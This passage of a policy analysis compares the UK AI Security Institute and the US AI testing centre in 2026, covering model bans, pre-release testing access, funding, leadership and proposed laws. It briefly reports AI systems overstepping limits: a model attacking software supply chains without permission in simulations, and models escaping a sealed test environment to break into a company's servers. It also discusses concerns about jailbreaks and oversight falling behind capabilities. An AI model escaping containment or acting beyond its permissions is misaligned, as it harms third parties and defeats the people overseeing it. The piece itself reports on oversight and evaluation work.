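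Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went beyond voluntary arrangements when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos, to the public three days before. Officials were concerned about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic disagreed that this concern justified the action but took both models offline for everyone. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that more than 100 security specialists asked the government to reverse the decision. They argued that the models were "not uniquely good" at hacking and that defenders needed them.

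The ban lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions at the start of July. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reported that Anthropic had agreed to add guardrails against misuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observed that the administration was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had previously indicated it would not.

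In the same weeks, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

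Several agencies now share the work of reviewing models. The US centre tests models under its agreements with developers, and other agencies contribute through the task force. The National Cyber Director's office has made the requests about who may see a model and when. The Commerce Department can enforce a ban through export controls. The exact division of work is not public. On 4 August the White House met technology companies to settle the review process, which would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies would see the details.

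Limiting the review to closed models is practical, since the government can't delay a Chinese developer's release. But this leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after publication.

### Britain loses and regains early access

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved users only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the institute the model to test before launch, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic explained that only some US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to widen the group. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. British officials seem to have been more worried in private. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain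 that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

The institute still had access to OpenAI's models. It tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week, and on 28 September it reported that in simulations Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports the administration's explanation that it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. An official said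 the US went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

That explanation is somewhat convincing. A model that finds software flaws quickly endangers any network whose owners haven't yet used the model to find and fix the flaws in it. The June order had also promised the US government first access. It is less clear whether the policy covered every model. Astra would fit the policy only if American testers had finished with it before British testers began, which neither government has confirmed.

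The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan was about to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, which is also Britain's argument for having an outside body test their models. The White House gave no public reason for the reversal and did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

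The 17 days usually given for the episode is the time between the two newspaper reports. The dates of the request and its withdrawal are not public. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days from its launch to the report of the reversal, and neither the institute nor Anthropic appears to have announced a British test of it since. The institute lost access despite its technical reputation, and a minister had to intervene to restore it.

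### The American reports stop

On 10 June, Mahasenan (2026) reported in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that the White House, citing national security, had told the US centre to stop publishing evaluations of advanced models. Testing would continue, but the results would go to other parts of government. A detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker, but outside researchers need such accounts to judge whether the tests are any good.

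The halt was not complete, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. The administration may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the instruction. Either way, the centre kept publishing the weaknesses of foreign models while its findings about American ones stayed inside government. In August lawmakers were pressing technology companies about AI's cyber risks, AI Now reported, as the White House settled a review process whose terms were not public.

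The centre next published two guidance documents for other testers. One sets out key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, a subject that the British incident had made topical. The other is a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much better someone can do a task with a model's help than without it. Both carry the name CAISSI, so they date from autumn 2026 at the earliest, and both were on NIST's website by 5 December. The centre is taking comments on the uplift draft until 22 February 2027.

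The latest evaluation of a particular model in NIST's list is the one on Kimi K3, which the two bodies last updated on 12 August. The list leaves out the GLM-5.2 report, so a later evaluation could exist elsewhere on the site.

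## Money, staff, legal standing and outside verdicts in 2026

Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the US centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That ceiling is no higher than the centre's 2024/25 funding. The UK AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. At $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October, that is about $89 million, or nearly nine times the US ceiling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the ratio at about eight to one.

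The UK institute can also plan further ahead. The government's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At £66 million a year, that would last about 3.6 years. The US centre is funded year by year, which makes it harder for the centre to promise researchers lasting jobs.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package of AI spending days before the October budget, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that the package includes an additional £120 million for the UK institute. The newspaper doesn't say what period the money covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure. If the government spread it over three years, the institute would have about £106 million a year, or 14 times the American ceiling.

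In June 2026 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its whole workforce, including policy and operations teams, grew from dozens to hundreds in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, an announcement about one of the institute's managers. The institute has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. It also has more than £15 million for research grants, which exceeds the US centre's entire yearly budget.

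ABC News calls the US centre "tiny" but gives no headcount. Roughly, if each employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, its $10 million budget would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Specialists on loan from other agencies would add to that number, but the UK institute probably still has at least twice as many technical staff.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
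| Yearly budget | £66 million (June 2026) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
| New money | £120 million, announced October 2026 | $20 million a year proposed in a bill (June 2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026) | Under 50, as a rough estimate from the budget |
| Head | Henry de Zoete, since August 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting, since July 2026 |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, since 2023 |
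| Legal basis | Ministers' decision, no statute | Executive decision, no statute |

### Changes at the top

In April 2026 the US centre hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and been a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official described the appointment as interim from the outset, and that the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November. Arvind Raman, who already runs the whole of NIST, is acting head.

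The centre took on no new role when it received its third name, CAISSI. The duties on NIST's website in late November closely match those Lutnick listed in June 2025, except that "SI", for super intelligence, replaces "AI".

A change in who sees the centre's work may matter more. ABC News reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence is thin, as it comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre's published mandate already includes coordinating with the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, but reporting goes further than coordination. White House offices had already intervened in who could see new models, and an informal reporting line could let them influence the technical findings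 behind such decisions without leaving a public record.

The UK institute also changed leaders, but with less disruption. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to a senior post in DSIT in 2025 and that Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete replaced him. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also reports that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Burnikell provides some continuity, having been head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams.

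De Zoete is a technology founder and political adviser. He worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He also helped set up the institute under Rishi Sunak. A Labour government put him in charge, which suggests that support for the institute crosses party lines, but not that the institute is distant from politics.

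Jade Leung stepped down as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the end of September, for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

The UK institute is also close to the head of government, as Leung's two former jobs show. Since July it has been part of the Cabinet Office, which is also responsible for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI. The AI Taskforce, also at the centre of government, has orders to "unlock the opportunities" of the technology. The institute's testers therefore work alongside officials whose job is to promote the technology being tested. The British government published its new arrangement, whereas the American one became known through anonymous sources.

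Ties to industry are a further concern in Britain. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford's case concerns ARIA, but the institute recruits from the same small group of companies and advisers.

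### The directors' letter

On Sunday 29 November the institute's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter. De Zoete and Burnikell signed it (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and AI Security Institute (2026) lists it as published by Burnham's office the next day. Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

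The first passage was about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The directors saw evidence that this was speeding up development but called it "highly uncertain" how far it would go. One possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the second passage, they wrote that, on the current course, capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were equally uncertain about that judgement.

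Burnham responded with four principles. People must keep control of AI at every level and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good ends, and the most capable models should be kept out of the wrong hands. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presented the speech as a call for countries to act together.

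The US centre's focus on "demonstrable risks" leaves it little room for a letter like this. But the letter is weaker evidence of the UK institute's independence than it seems, because it arrived the day before a speech that Burnham had prepared with "considerable advice", and it supported what he wanted to say. A public warning that embarrassed the government would be stronger evidence.

### Two attempts at a law

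Neither body is established in law. In the US, the House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill that would give the centre a statutory basis. The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to give the centre $100 million a year, slightly more than the UK institute's current £66 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Roll Call reports that he and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, both wanted more money but left the figure for later. The committee also advanced bills giving NIST more voluntary work on AI, including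 a programme to track flaws in AI systems.

The bill does not appear to have become law by late November. It would name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the centre was still using the name CAISSI, and ABC News was still reporting a $10 million budget. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal footing and limit state AI laws. Combining the two might win the centre new supporters, but it would also tie the centre's future to a much more divisive issue.

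A statute would make the centre harder for a later president to abolish, but would not necessarily give it more power over developers. Roll Call's account of the bill mentions no requirement for companies to hand over their models.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that make the most advanced models. In September 2026, Onwurah asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering statutory requirements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that in mid-November the institute still had no legal power to compel access. Burnham's principles of 30 November point towards statutory requirements, since independent checks and rapid incident reports would be hard to guarantee through voluntary commitments. But he did not present the principles as a bill; he offered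 them as the start of an international conversation, to continue through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

CFG suggested in 2024 that binding rules might either damage the institute's working relationships with AI companies or stop companies from backing out of voluntary promises. The White House's hold on British access in September 2026 strengthened the second argument, but it also exposed a limit that CFG did not consider. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily make an American company hand over an unreleased model that the US government had asked it to withhold.

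### What outside observers have judged

Outside opinion mostly favours the UK institute. CFG's early comparison drew on published documents and on interviews with staff at the institutes and researchers who study them. It assigned the British and American bodies the same three roles (research, standard setting and international coordination), using a scheme inspired by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. It found that they differed in money, speed and hiring. CFG expected the UK institute to remain the leader, and thought the US centre could become a key player if it won long-term funding and support from both parties. The centre has not received that funding, so the forecast has held up well.

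But CFG compared resources and early activity, and said it was too early for firm conclusions about which kind of institute was more effective. Some of its interviewees worked for the bodies it compared.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri went further in November 2026, calling the UK institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. They also say that organisations elsewhere use its evaluation tools and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. This is a respectable record, but the count of vulnerabilities comes from the annual report of DSIT, the department that ran the institute. The use of its tools and the creation of similar bodies show that other testers value its work, but not that models became safer.

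Their main worry is that the institute can no longer take early access to models for granted, so they argue that it should develop other work. For example, they propose that it help British AI-testing firms become trusted suppliers to government and private customers. They acknowledge that this would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit. It would also give the institute a stake in the industry's commercial success, bringing it closer to the American centre's mixed role. They think Britain could act as an honest broker on technical questions because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. They also warn against turning the institute into a research funder, although it already gives out grants.

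Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) credits the institute with "world-leading" technical credibility, but this is an expert's opinion in a short commentary, not based on a comparison of test results. The piece is more useful on the limits of testing before release. In July OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal research and before any government review would have begun. Testing before release has the same limit for AI building AI, which the directors fear, since that work also happens inside the companies. Burnham's suggestion of placing independent experts in the laboratories would address this problem more directly than more tests at launch.

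The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described the UK institute in May as a blueprint for others, and noted that the Trump administration was considering vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. The US, which has its own testing centre, was apparently learning from the UK institute. By October the mood in Westminster was more doubtful. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

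The US centre has fewer admirers, but it has advantages that more funding can't give the British institute. The leading Western developers are American companies, and the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could force one of them to withdraw a model. The centre's methods could also spread through industry via NIST's standards work, without a regulator. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That may reflect respect for its work, though a company also has reasons to prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

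Supporters of the White House link told ABC News that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is plausible, since the centre has had no permanent director since July and no budget increase. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Neither side has shown a case in which the White House changed a technical result. Such a case is hard to find because the halt in publishing prevents outsiders from comparing the centre's conclusions with what the government then did.

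### Effects on developers' decisions

None of these assessments measured whether either body changed what developers did. The best evidence is still the 2025 accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic, which show that testing led to some fixes. Those accounts don't show how many findings the companies ignored, whether their own staff would have found the same flaws, or whether a test ever delayed a release.

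To answer those questions, a researcher would need the confidential reports that the testers sent to each company and a record of what the company changed before launch. The UK institute could publish a summary of this information without naming models, as it did in its trends report. The disruption of September 2026 might also allow a rough comparison, if the same company released some models with British testing and others without it. But it would be hard to attribute even a large difference to the UK institute, because there would be so few models and American testers and the companies' own staff also examine them.
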